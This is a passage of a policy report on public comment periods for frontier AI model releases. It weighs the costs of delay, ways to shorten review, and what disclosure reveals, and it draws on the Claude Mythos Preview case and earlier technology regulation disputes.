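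*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) tests McGarity's thesis against every rule that the Department of the Interior proposed through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990. The department's output of both proposals and final rules rose by more than 50% after 1975, although McGarity's thesis implied that it should fall. The department finished nearly 89% of its proposals in the earlier period and nearly 88% in the later one. The strongest sign of a change was in how long rules took, but Yackee and Yackee judged the overall evidence for ossification mixed and relatively weak.

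Their earlier study, Yackee and Yackee (2010), covered all active federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements may speed rules up at first, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking’s efficiency* reports that the median rule in the Yackees' research took no more than twelve months. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong studied 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published the view that ossification is "hardly a government-wide problem".

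Pierce, who was not persuaded by the Interior study, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that a "veritable army" of specialists in particular agencies consider ossification a source of serious problems. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a count of rules, but a count would miss any rule that an agency never proposed because it expected years of trouble, and the experts might know of such cases. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this.

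Interior's output also rose for a reason that has little to do with procedure. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and the Fish and Wildlife Service then issued many rules listing particular species. The Service's output rose by more than 170%, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 36% fewer final rules than before. Listing one species takes much less work than setting a national limit on a pollutant.

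The two sides are probably describing different kinds of rules. Agencies seem able to issue ordinary rules in about a year, but take several years to issue expensive, contested ones. A binding safety standard for frontier models would be expensive and contested. A notice about one model release could be more like a species listing, if the law kept the question narrow and most of the evidence already existed.

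### How far AI moves during a comment period

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

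Growth during a wait equals 2 raised to the number of doublings, which is the wait in months divided by 3.6. A 120-day wait is about 3.94 months, or 1.09 doublings, which gives 2.1-fold growth.

| Wait | Growth in time horizon | What a 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 120 days (60 for comment, 60 for reply) | 2.1-fold | 58 hours |
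| Two years | About 100-fold | About 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work |

These figures describe how far the newest models could advance while one finished model waits. If every frontier model had to wait 120 days, the public would always be using models about four months old, with roughly half the time horizon of the newest ones. But the public's models would still improve at the same rate, unless the lost sales slowed research.

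The two-year row shows why an impact statement at its usual pace would be useless for a particular model, since hardly anyone would want the model by the time the developer published the final statement. The exact figure of 100 is unreliable because small errors in the doubling time compound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% each time. Even so, a 10% error either way would put the two-year figure anywhere from about 67 to 170. In January, METR (2026) described a slower long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, which would give about 13-fold growth over two years. The 30-day figure hardly changes under any of these assumptions.

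Time horizon is also a poor measure of what people lose by waiting. METR's tasks are mostly in software and research. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. AI systems also fail half their attempts at tasks as long as their stated horizon, which is too unreliable for work such as pharmacy. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over.

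Equal multiples may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

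So a nurse who waits 120 days for a new model does not lose half its value. The calculation also does not measure how much the wait improves safety, which depends on whether people find a fault in that time and whether the developer fixes it.

### Who pays for the delay

During a delay, users lose the benefit of the new model over the one they already have. Suppose the new model would save a million workers 15 more minutes each working day than their current one does. Over a 30-day wait, which has about 20 working days, they would lose 5 million hours, worth $200 million at $40 an hour. The wait would prevent an equal expected loss if comments reduced the chance of a $200 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so people who agree about the cost of waiting can still disagree about whether to wait.

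Smaller firms are less able to withstand a delay. A large developer can keep selling its current model while the next one is under review. A start-up that has built its only product around the new model, and has enough cash for eight months, would spend half of that cash during a 120-day procedure.

People who defend computer systems may lose the most from delay. Levi and colleagues note that the June 2026 executive order provides for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get access to covered models, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. If a comment period also kept a covered model from these defenders, flaws would go unrepaired for longer, and criminals would keep using whatever models they already had. A law can avoid most of this harm by letting defenders use the model while the public comments.

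A country with a comment period could also fall behind its rivals, though more in trade than in defence. Its armed forces could still use a model during the wait, which would apply only to public sale. But its developers could lose foreign customers to a company that didn't have to wait. A 30-day wait would matter little against a rival that was a year behind, but a 120-day wait could erase a four-month lead.

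### What waiting can gain

Supporters of comment periods hope that waiting will reveal faults the developer missed or give a school time to redesign an exam. Anthropic's voluntary training delay of at least six weeks and OpenAI's two-week preview of GPT-5.6 suggest that developers can tolerate delays of this length, although the government had requested the preview.

A company that pauses voluntarily usually does so to complete a particular task, such as improving security, and can resume when it finishes. A statutory comment period would run its full length even if nobody had anything useful to say. Lawmakers could allow similar flexibility by letting an agency close the comment period after two weeks if no one had filed a well-supported objection, or extend it once if someone had found a serious fault. The agency should make this decision because the developer would nearly always want to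 close early.

### Exempting small changes

Environmental law already has several ways to avoid years of review for minor decisions, the most common being the categorical exclusion. Zapatka (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analysed a public database of 120,000 NEPA documents and found that agencies used exclusions for 91% of energy-related actions. Small solar projects usually got one, while larger ones were more likely to get a fuller review.

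Exclusions from the comment requirement would suit routine model updates. If a company made 20 updates a year and exclusions covered 18, only two would need a comment period. An agency could take comments once on the list of exempt changes, which might include faster responses, security fixes and corrections of factual errors.

Unlike a small solar farm, a small change to a model can have large effects. An exclusion should therefore depend on test results as well as on the developer's description of the change. An update might qualify only if the developer repeated its main safety tests and found no meaningful decline. The developer should also have to publish a short notice each time it relies on an exclusion, so that outsiders can challenge doubtful ones.

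### Reviewing a family of models once

Agencies can also study a class of projects in a single "programmatic" review and then write a shorter document for each project. In 2012 the Bureau of Land Management finished a review of solar development on public land across six south-western states. Companies later proposed three solar plants at Dry Lake in Nevada, one of the zones the bureau had chosen, and the bureau completed the project reviews in under ten months.

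Zapatka finds that such follow-up reviews are faster than standard ones but still rare for low-carbon energy. They may be faster partly because agencies choose easier projects for them. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a permitting bill that senators introduced in September, has a section on programmatic reviews.

A developer that released a large model and several smaller versions of it could go through one proceeding for all of them. The public would comment on the shared training data, expected uses and safeguards, and each smaller version would need only a brief supplement. Reusing that review for the next generation of models would work less well, because frontier models change faster than the desert at Dry Lake, which was much the same in 2015 as in 2012. After three years, the review would describe a model no longer in use.

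### Acting first and taking comments later

When an agency cannot wait, it can issue an interim final rule and take comments afterwards. In July 2021 several departments used one to protect patients from surprise medical bills. The law it implemented applied to insurance plans from January 2022, and the departments argued that a full comment process would leave insurers and hospitals too little time to prepare.

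The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well it works for agencies to issue a rule first and take comments later. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without a prior proposal. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of them and received some on 109. They later issued final rules in only 52 cases, and in 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments. They issued no final rule for the other 64 (55%).

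Agencies usually answer late comments when they return to a rule, but more than half the time they don't return to it. By then the rule is in force and the agency has other work. A developer whose model was already earning money would have even less reason to reopen the question.

Taking public comments afterwards is still the right procedure for emergency restrictions on a dangerous model. To make sure the agency revisits its decision, the restriction could lapse after 90 days unless the agency has published its responses to the comments.

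The same approach suits model releases less well. It might be tolerable for a closed model, with a similar expiry date on the permission to sell, because a developer that failed to answer serious objections could withdraw the model. But officials would hesitate to cut off customers who depended on it. Taking comments after release would be pointless for open weights, because they cannot be withdrawn once published.

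GAO also describes the direct final rule, which takes effect on a stated date unless someone sends an adverse comment, in which case the agency must withdraw it. The FDA issued one on partially hydrogenated oils in food. Agencies issued only 12 major rules this way in the period and withdrew none of them in response to comments. Updates that fell just outside an exclusion could be issued this way, with a two-week notice and no further delay if nobody objected. An objection would have to include some evidence, because otherwise a rival could delay every update with a one-line email.

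### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans already work this way for medical software. A plan lists the changes a company intends to make, how it will test each one, and the results required. In February 2020 the agency authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart. Its maker, Caption Health, used such a plan to cover future modifications.

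Of these methods, this one fits model updates best, because the public could comment on the plan while the developer was still deciding how to test. It works well for Caption Guidance because the software has one job, and a cardiologist can judge whether an image is good enough. A hospital's triage system built on a frontier model could have an equally clear plan. The frontier model itself has thousands of uses, so its developer could use the plan to set limits for the most dangerous abilities but could not promise much about the rest.

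### A schedule for a new frontier model

None of these shortcuts suits the first release of a much more capable closed model, when public comment is most useful. The best way to save time there is to run the comment period alongside work already under way. The public could comment while the government had its 30 days of access under the June 2026 order. The developer could answer the comments over the next two weeks, while trusted partners used the model to repair their systems. It could then release the model to everyone on day 44.

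This schedule would add no delay for a developer that already planned to use the full 30 days and a two-week preview. A developer that planned to give officials only two days would wait about four weeks longer. Two weeks is enough for either developer to answer a few dozen well-supported objections but not to retrain a model, so a serious fault would still delay the release. Commenters would have to work from a written description, because only the developer and the government would have the model during those 30 days.

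## What advance publication would reveal

If a developer's description of an unreleased model were published for comment, criminals, foreign governments and rival companies could read it too. A file that helps the public judge a powerful model could easily contain several information hazards, which is what researchers call true facts that could help someone do harm.

The security objection to publication is that attackers could learn what the model can do, find weaknesses in its safeguards, or decide that its weights are worth stealing, and that rivals could learn how the developer built it. Each of these four risks comes mainly from a different document, so a developer can often publish one document and hold back another.

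### What each document would give away

Attackers would learn most about a model's abilities from the full test record, which contains the tasks, the model's step-by-step work and any working attack it produced. A short summary would show them that the model is worth obtaining, but bring them little closer to attacking anyone. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is a summary of this kind, published when the public could not use the model. It reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. More detail about hacking tests can follow once programmers have fixed the software involved. Details about biological weapons may have to stay secret indefinitely, because people's vulnerability to them cannot be fixed in the same way.

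Testers who try to make the model do things it should refuse report weaknesses in its safeguards. Publishing the methods that worked would let anyone use them from the day of release. A developer could instead publish how often the attempts succeeded for each type of harm, so that commenters could ask why a particular rate is so high. It could publish the methods after blocking them, unless they still worked on other companies' models.

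The security plan is the document that would most help someone steal the model. Commenters seldom need to know where a developer stores the weights or which contractors can access them. The notice itself adds some risk by revealing that a valuable model exists. But the launch would give thieves the same motive, so a 30-day notice of a closed model mainly lets them start a month earlier.

To be useful, a notice must state the model's main abilities and release date, both of which would help competitors plan. It can leave out training methods, which rivals would most like to know, but even a one-line announcement that something is possible may persuade another company or country to try it.

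### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but did not plan to make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

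The announcement was fairly detailed. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that programmers had already fixed, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company hasn't changed them.

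Outsiders could do a lot with this information. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison published a blog post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier was less satisfied. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he found something "fishy" in figures showing many flaws and few repairs, and called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust.

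The most thorough outside check was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about 15 public benchmarks. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, which is among the most heavily checked software in the world.

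Epoch AI also explained that some sceptics had thought Mythos Preview no better than a competitor because some test results came from an early version, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. A public notice should therefore identify the exact version that produced each result. Identifying the version reveals nothing useful to an attacker.

So a developer can announce a dangerous ability, supply enough evidence for a serious public argument, and still share the model and details of the unrepaired flaws with only a small group. This is strong evidence against the claim that public notice necessarily gives attackers the means to misuse a model. It is weaker evidence for a comment period, because Anthropic chose the partners and the terms and had no duty to answer Schneier or anyone else.

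The restrictions on access also failed almost at once. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum accessed the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's location partly from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. The breach supports keeping storage details out of a public notice, but the group seems to have got in through a contractor's access and an earlier leak rather than anything in the announcement. They may still have learned from the announcement that the model was worth looking for.

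The selected organisations' head start did not give everyone enough time either. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May estimated that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, found by several Claude models, and 629 repairs, or about 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some reports may be false alarms and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Even so, most of the flaws would still have been unrepaired at the end of a 30-day notice period.

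Other developers soon caught up. About five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released a model with strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Zhipu had delayed publishing the weights on safety grounds, and a researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed it was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify a delay that way. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's announcement sped up Zhipu's work.

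According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model by 6 October. That is mildly reassuring, although victims often don't know which model an attacker used.

Hacking is also an unusually favourable case for early notice, because defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems. People warned that a model could help someone make a pathogen could do much less to prepare during the notice period.

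### Software flaws and secrets that expire

Security researchers have long faced a version of this conflict. If they publish a flaw immediately, criminals can use it before anyone repairs it, but if they stay silent, the company responsible may never repair it. Their compromise, called coordinated disclosure, is to report the flaw privately and usually give the company 90 days to repair it before making it public. If the repair comes sooner, the researcher typically waits about another 45 days so that users can install it.

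Better AI models have made software vulnerabilities harder to keep secret. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days before disclosure for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company explains that once one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It also admits that some serious flaws it reported had passed the old 90-day limit without becoming public, and it is giving their maintainers 30 more days.

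Under the new rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. When criminals are already using a flaw, the target falls to seven days.

A law on AI notices could copy the expiry dates. A developer that withheld a test result because of an unrepaired weakness would have to name a date for publishing it, and would need someone else's permission to extend that date. Someone outside the company would also need the power to publish the result. A researcher who finds a software flaw can usually publish it even if the company objects, but a developer describing its own model controls both the secret and most of the evidence.

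Project Glasswing also shows that secrecy can hinder defence, since a bank supervisor who doesn't know about a flaw can't ask banks whether they have repaired it. According to Tech Brew, partners first asked for confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic later loosened them so that important findings could spread more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had been pressing privately for such a change, because most of them were outside the programme.

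### A review the public could not see

The Supreme Court considered much stricter secrecy in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, decided on 1 December 1981. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the US Navy had built 48 earth-covered weapons stores at West Loch in Hawaii. The stores could hold nuclear weapons, but Navy rules forbade the Navy to confirm or deny that they did. The Navy's short environmental assessment found no significant effect, and the Navy prepared no full impact statement. Opponents sued because the assessment ignored the risk of a nuclear accident near three air facilities.

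As a compromise, an appeals court proposed that the Navy publish a "hypothetical" impact statement, describing what storing nuclear weapons at West Loch would involve without admitting that it stored any. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had never asked for such a document. The National Environmental Policy Act makes publication subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified information. If the Navy did propose to store nuclear weapons there, it would have to consider the environmental consequences, perhaps in a statement written only for internal use. But the Court held that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny", because a trial would reveal whether it had proposed to store the weapons.

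Congress could therefore require a thorough review of an AI model and keep all of it from the public. But the public might then not know whether the review took place, just as residents near West Loch could not find out whether the Navy had done one. An AI law would need to give someone outside the reviewing agency clearance to check that the review took place and the right to say so publicly.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but stressed that an agency must still do the review even when secrecy excuses it from publishing. He pointed to military regulations that told officials, where feasible, to put classified material in annexes so that they could release the rest. A developer could likewise put secrets in annexes as it writes its safety report, which is much easier than cutting them out of a finished document.

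The appeals court's idea, though rejected, might also suit AI if Congress wrote it into law. The government could publish a general assessment of what models with advanced hacking ability might do to hospitals and power grids, and take comments on it without revealing how any particular model had scored.

### Trade secrets

Developers also want to keep information such as training methods from competitors, because disclosing it would cost them money. That harm differs from the injuries strangers may suffer if an attacker learns how to defeat a safeguard. Lawmakers can reasonably protect both kinds of information but demand much better reasons for hiding commercial information when people's safety depends on it.

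Reisman and colleagues, writing about software that public agencies buy, accept that parts of a system have commercial value. They doubt that this applies to the system's existence, the agency's purpose in acquiring it, or the results of the agency's own assessment. They propose that agencies' contracts require vendors to waive secrecy over information about testing, performance and unequal effects on different groups.

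This answer works less well for an unreleased commercial model. A police department loses little if a competitor hears about its software, but a developer's rivals could bring forward their own launches, and its customers could stop buying the current model while they wait for the new one. No agency is buying the model, so none can demand a waiver in a contract, and a legislature would have to impose the duty.

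Still, developers publish such information when it benefits them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's existence, abilities, partners and future prices while it had no plan to make the model generally available. If a company had advertised its last model weeks before most customers could use it, it would struggle to argue that a short description of its next one was a vital secret.

Training data is a harder case. Nurses can comment on a model's medical errors without knowing what it was trained on, but artists who object to companies using their work can say little about a notice that omits the data. A list of the main types of source, stating whether the developer had permission to use each, would help these artists without showing rivals exactly what data the developer used.

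### Who would see what

These distinctions suggest giving different readers access to different parts of the file. Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has given security professionals three tiers of access, based on trust, to the company's most capable models with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work. A law could create similar tiers of access to documents.

| Reader | What they could see | When more people could see it |
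|---|---|---|
| The public | The model's name and version, intended uses, affected communities, release dates, a summary of test results including failures, and a list of everything withheld | At the start of the comment period |
| Cleared reviewers | Full test reports, unrepaired weaknesses and supervised use of the model | When the developer has fixed the problem, or on a set date |
| Government only | Classified tests, detailed results on weapons, and intelligence about likely attackers | When officials declassify it, after a review at fixed intervals |

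The executive order's classified benchmarks would stay in the last row. Details of how a company guards its weights don't fit well in any row, because each extra copy of those details could be stolen. An inspector could examine them on the company's premises and report only whether the protection was adequate.

Cleared reviewers could include independent evaluators, university researchers, and security staff from hospitals or banks. Affected communities should be able to nominate some of them, since a panel of security specialists might not notice that a model gives dangerous advice about childbirth. But each additional reviewer increases the chance of a leak. If every reviewer had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking, a group of 20 would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 200 about a 63% chance. A safer arrangement would have a small group read everything and larger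 groups read only the parts they understand best.

Anthropic's dashboard shows how information could move between these groups over time. Before the company reports a flaw to a maintainer, the public sees only a hash and a date. Once the company has reported it, the public can also see how serious the flaw is, and after the deadline passes, which software was affected. A developer could likewise publish a hash of its full safety report on the first day of the comment period. If it released the report a year later, anyone could check that nobody had changed it, although a matching hash would not show that the report was honest or complete.

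### Disputes over redaction

Someone has to decide whether a developer has hidden too much, and Khan proposed that an independent party rule on contested redactions. OpenAI's blueprint makes exceptions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information, which Khan warns are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The developer has an obvious reason to interpret them broadly. The agency that reviewed the model might have one too, if the hidden pages showed that it had missed something. A small office with security clearance and no part in the review would be a better judge. The law would have to give it explicit power to read classified material. Otherwise, the government could try to keep a dispute away from it, as the Navy kept one away from the courts.

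The office would also have to rule quickly, since a ruling that took six weeks would come too late for a 30-day comment period. Lawmakers could keep disputed security information secret until the office ruled, but pause the comment period in the meantime. Developers would then have a reason to redact as little as possible, because every doubtful redaction could delay the launch. To prevent rivals from filing challenges just to cause delay, the office could dismiss weak ones within a day or two without pausing the comment period. For disputed trade secrets, it could order publication unless the developer showed within a few days what specific loss it would suffer.

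Critics can still object that redaction would leave the notice without substance. A developer could publish a page saying that it had tested for serious risks, found them acceptable and withheld the results for security reasons, and nobody could write a useful comment on that. The government refused to release even part of its 30 records on the federal review framework, which shows how much officials may withhold when they make that decision themselves.

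A list of facts that no one may redact would prevent the least informative notices. It could include the model's intended uses, who tested it and for how long, which kinds of risk they examined, how often the safeguards failed, and whether any tester advised against release. The developer would also have to describe each redacted passage in general terms, so that readers could tell a withheld page of weapons results from a withheld chapter on medical errors.

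Even a well-drafted list would leave the public poorly informed about the most dangerous abilities. A nurse could comment on published error rates for drug doses, but someone worried about biological weapons would have to trust reviewers who had read the evidence but could not discuss it. Those reviewers could at least publish how many of them thought the developer should delay the release.

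## Public comment on earlier technologies

Studies of rulemaking compare comments with the text of a rule and usually stop once the agency has published the final version. A few older disputes about new technologies have gone on long enough to show what happened next. For each, one can ask what the proposal was, who commented, what changed, and whether the result was better by a standard others can check. The last question is the hardest, and in some cases the answer depends on the standard.

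### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and make people ill. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that ranked laboratory precautions from P1, the least strict, to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts.

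Harvard's first public notice of its plans for recombinant DNA research didn't mention recombinant DNA, according to the historian Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). The notice, in the classified section of a local newspaper, advertised a meeting about plans to "renovate" space for work on cells and viruses, and few people came. Four months later a weekly newspaper ran a cover story on the hazards of the research. One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it, and Vellucci called hearings.

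*Current Opinion*, a 1976 account by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, describes overflow crowds at two hearings in June and July. At the second, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 precautions. It also voted to set up a review board.

In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral people because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and most who understood the subject already had a fixed view. He chose residents instead, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. They could hire consultants with his approval,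 and they could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT.

The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to the local news site Cambridge Day. None of them had done biological research. They agreed unanimously that the work should go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council made these law by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned P4 research and added several requirements to the NIH guidelines:

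- a safety manual and compulsory training for all laboratory staff
- laboratory technicians, and at least one outside resident, on each institution's biohazards committee
- tests of the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
- attempts to detect whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, and an investigation of any unusual illness.

A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close it.

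Public objections caused these changes, since the council had no plan to regulate the research before the hearings. It is less clear whether the changes made anyone safer. Biologists' concern about the technique faded in the following years, so a laboratory without the extra safeguards might have done no harm either. The rules also hindered some research. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge had forbidden experiments that the NIH allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, expecting delays, did important gene-cloning work at a British biological-warfare laboratory.

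The ordinance did well by another standard, because people could plan around its rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge, despite its stricter rules, because the battle there "has been fought" and nearby towns were still uncertain. A second company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to question the plan, the city considered banning the research, and the company gave up on the site. It moved to Cambridge in 1982 after a similar dispute in Boston. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) also concludes that the strict ordinance was good for business. But both companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and might have come to Cambridge anyway.

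By 1979 the Cambridge committee that enforced the ordinance had lost too many members to function. An enquiry from Biogen then revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the whole ordinance in 1978. Biogen helped write a replacement. During those discussions the review board found that some sewers near the company's site were wooden, more than 100 years old and known to leak into basements. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it, but in June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to take samples from the drains.

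Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. It refused annual public permit reviews because the city could then withdraw permission after the company had spent millions of dollars on the site. The council settled for annual inspections. AI developers would probably object to yearly comment periods for the same reason.

### Drone identification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed a major technical requirement after a comment period. Its *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) proposed that drones identify themselves in flight through both a radio broadcast that people nearby could receive and an internet connection to a network. The FAA took comments until 2 March 2020.

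The FAA received about 53,000 comments on its proposed Remote ID rule for drones. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2020), hobbyists and commercial pilots worried about privacy, extra costs and the older drones they owned. Some wrote a line or two, while the manufacturer DJI filed a long document criticizing the proposal and suggesting fixes. The final rule dropped the requirement that drones send identification data over the internet but still required them to broadcast it. The FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021) lists this change first.

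Public comments may not have been the only reason the FAA dropped the internet channel. A group of drone companies that had told the agency how the channel could work had also identified several problems with it. According to Aviation Today (2021), the FAA said it made the change because it wanted a simpler approach and broadcasts met current safety and security needs.

The new rule was better for hobbyists who fly in fields with no phone signal, but whether it was better for privacy is a matter of opinion. A broadcast exposes a flight to anyone nearby with a receiver, whereas a network exposes it to whoever runs the network, so people who commented on privacy could reasonably have wanted either. Wing, a drone delivery company, opposed the change and argued that people would not accept similar surveillance of road deliveries. Amazon had suggested encrypting a drone's position and speed while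 giving the police access to them.

The FAA could make this change cheaply because hardly anyone had yet spent money on compliance. FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) gave manufacturers until September 2022 and pilots until September 2023 to comply. A drone user later sued, arguing partly that the agency had not adequately answered some comments. The D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rule and found that the FAA need not respond to "purely speculative comments".

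### Airport body scanners

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using body scanners at airports in 2007, at first only for passengers who had already gone through a metal detector. The early machines made a crude image of the passenger's unclothed body, which an officer viewed in another room. In May 2009, more than 30 organisations asked the government to stop using the scanners for routine screening until it held a 90-day public rulemaking. The TSA answered their concerns about the scanners but ignored the request for a rulemaking. In early 2010 it decided to use scanners everywhere, and by the end of that year it had 486 at 78 airports.

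The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued the TSA over its use of airport scanners. The agency claimed exemptions from section 553's notice-and-comment requirement, arguing that its decision was procedural, interpretive and a statement of policy. The D.C. Circuit rejected all three arguments in *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (2011). The judges wrote that few regulatory procedures "impose directly and significantly upon so many members of the public". They let the TSA keep using the scanners, because stopping would have disrupted airport security, but told it to act promptly to meet the notice-and-comment requirement.

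The TSA opened its comment period 20 months later, in March 2013. EPIC's *Public Opposes TSA Nude Body Scanners* (2013) reported that the agency had received almost 2,000 comments by April and that they were overwhelmingly opposed. EPIC was on one side of the dispute, but the TSA's own summary also records many objections about privacy, health, cost and effectiveness. Supporters included people with metal implants, who set off metal detectors and preferred a scan to a pat-down. EPIC's *D.C. Circuit Orders TSA to Produce Schedule for Final Rule* (2015) reports that the court had to order the agency to produce a schedule for its final rule in 2015.

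TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the final rule, appeared nearly five years after the judgment. By then the agency had about 793 scanners at 157 airports. It made three main changes in response to comments:

1. It replaced its definition of a scanner, which commenters had found too broad, with one that Congress had written in 2012.
2. It required software that shows a generic outline instead of the passenger's body.
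3. It improved its economic analysis, adding an estimate that the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5 to 24 years to cover their cost.

The second change matters most to passengers, but the comments did not cause it. Congress had required the software in 2012, and every scanner had it by May 2013, while the comment period was still open. EPIC's lawsuit and the publicity around it may have influenced Congress. The third change gave critics a figure they could dispute, but the TSA had already spent most of the money.

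In 2011 any passenger could refuse a scan and be searched by hand instead, but the final rule provided only that passengers could "generally" do so. EPIC complained in *TSA Ignores Federal Court, Public Comments and Mandates Airport Body Scanners* (2016) that the agency had disregarded the comments. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected the remaining challenges in a few paragraphs, finding the agency's answers adequate and deferring to it on national security.

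A 90-day comment period starting in May 2009 would have ended before the TSA decided to use scanners everywhere. Writing a rule would have taken longer, but the agency was still field-testing the scanners at a few airports and could have changed its plans at much lower cost than later.

### Cryptographic standards

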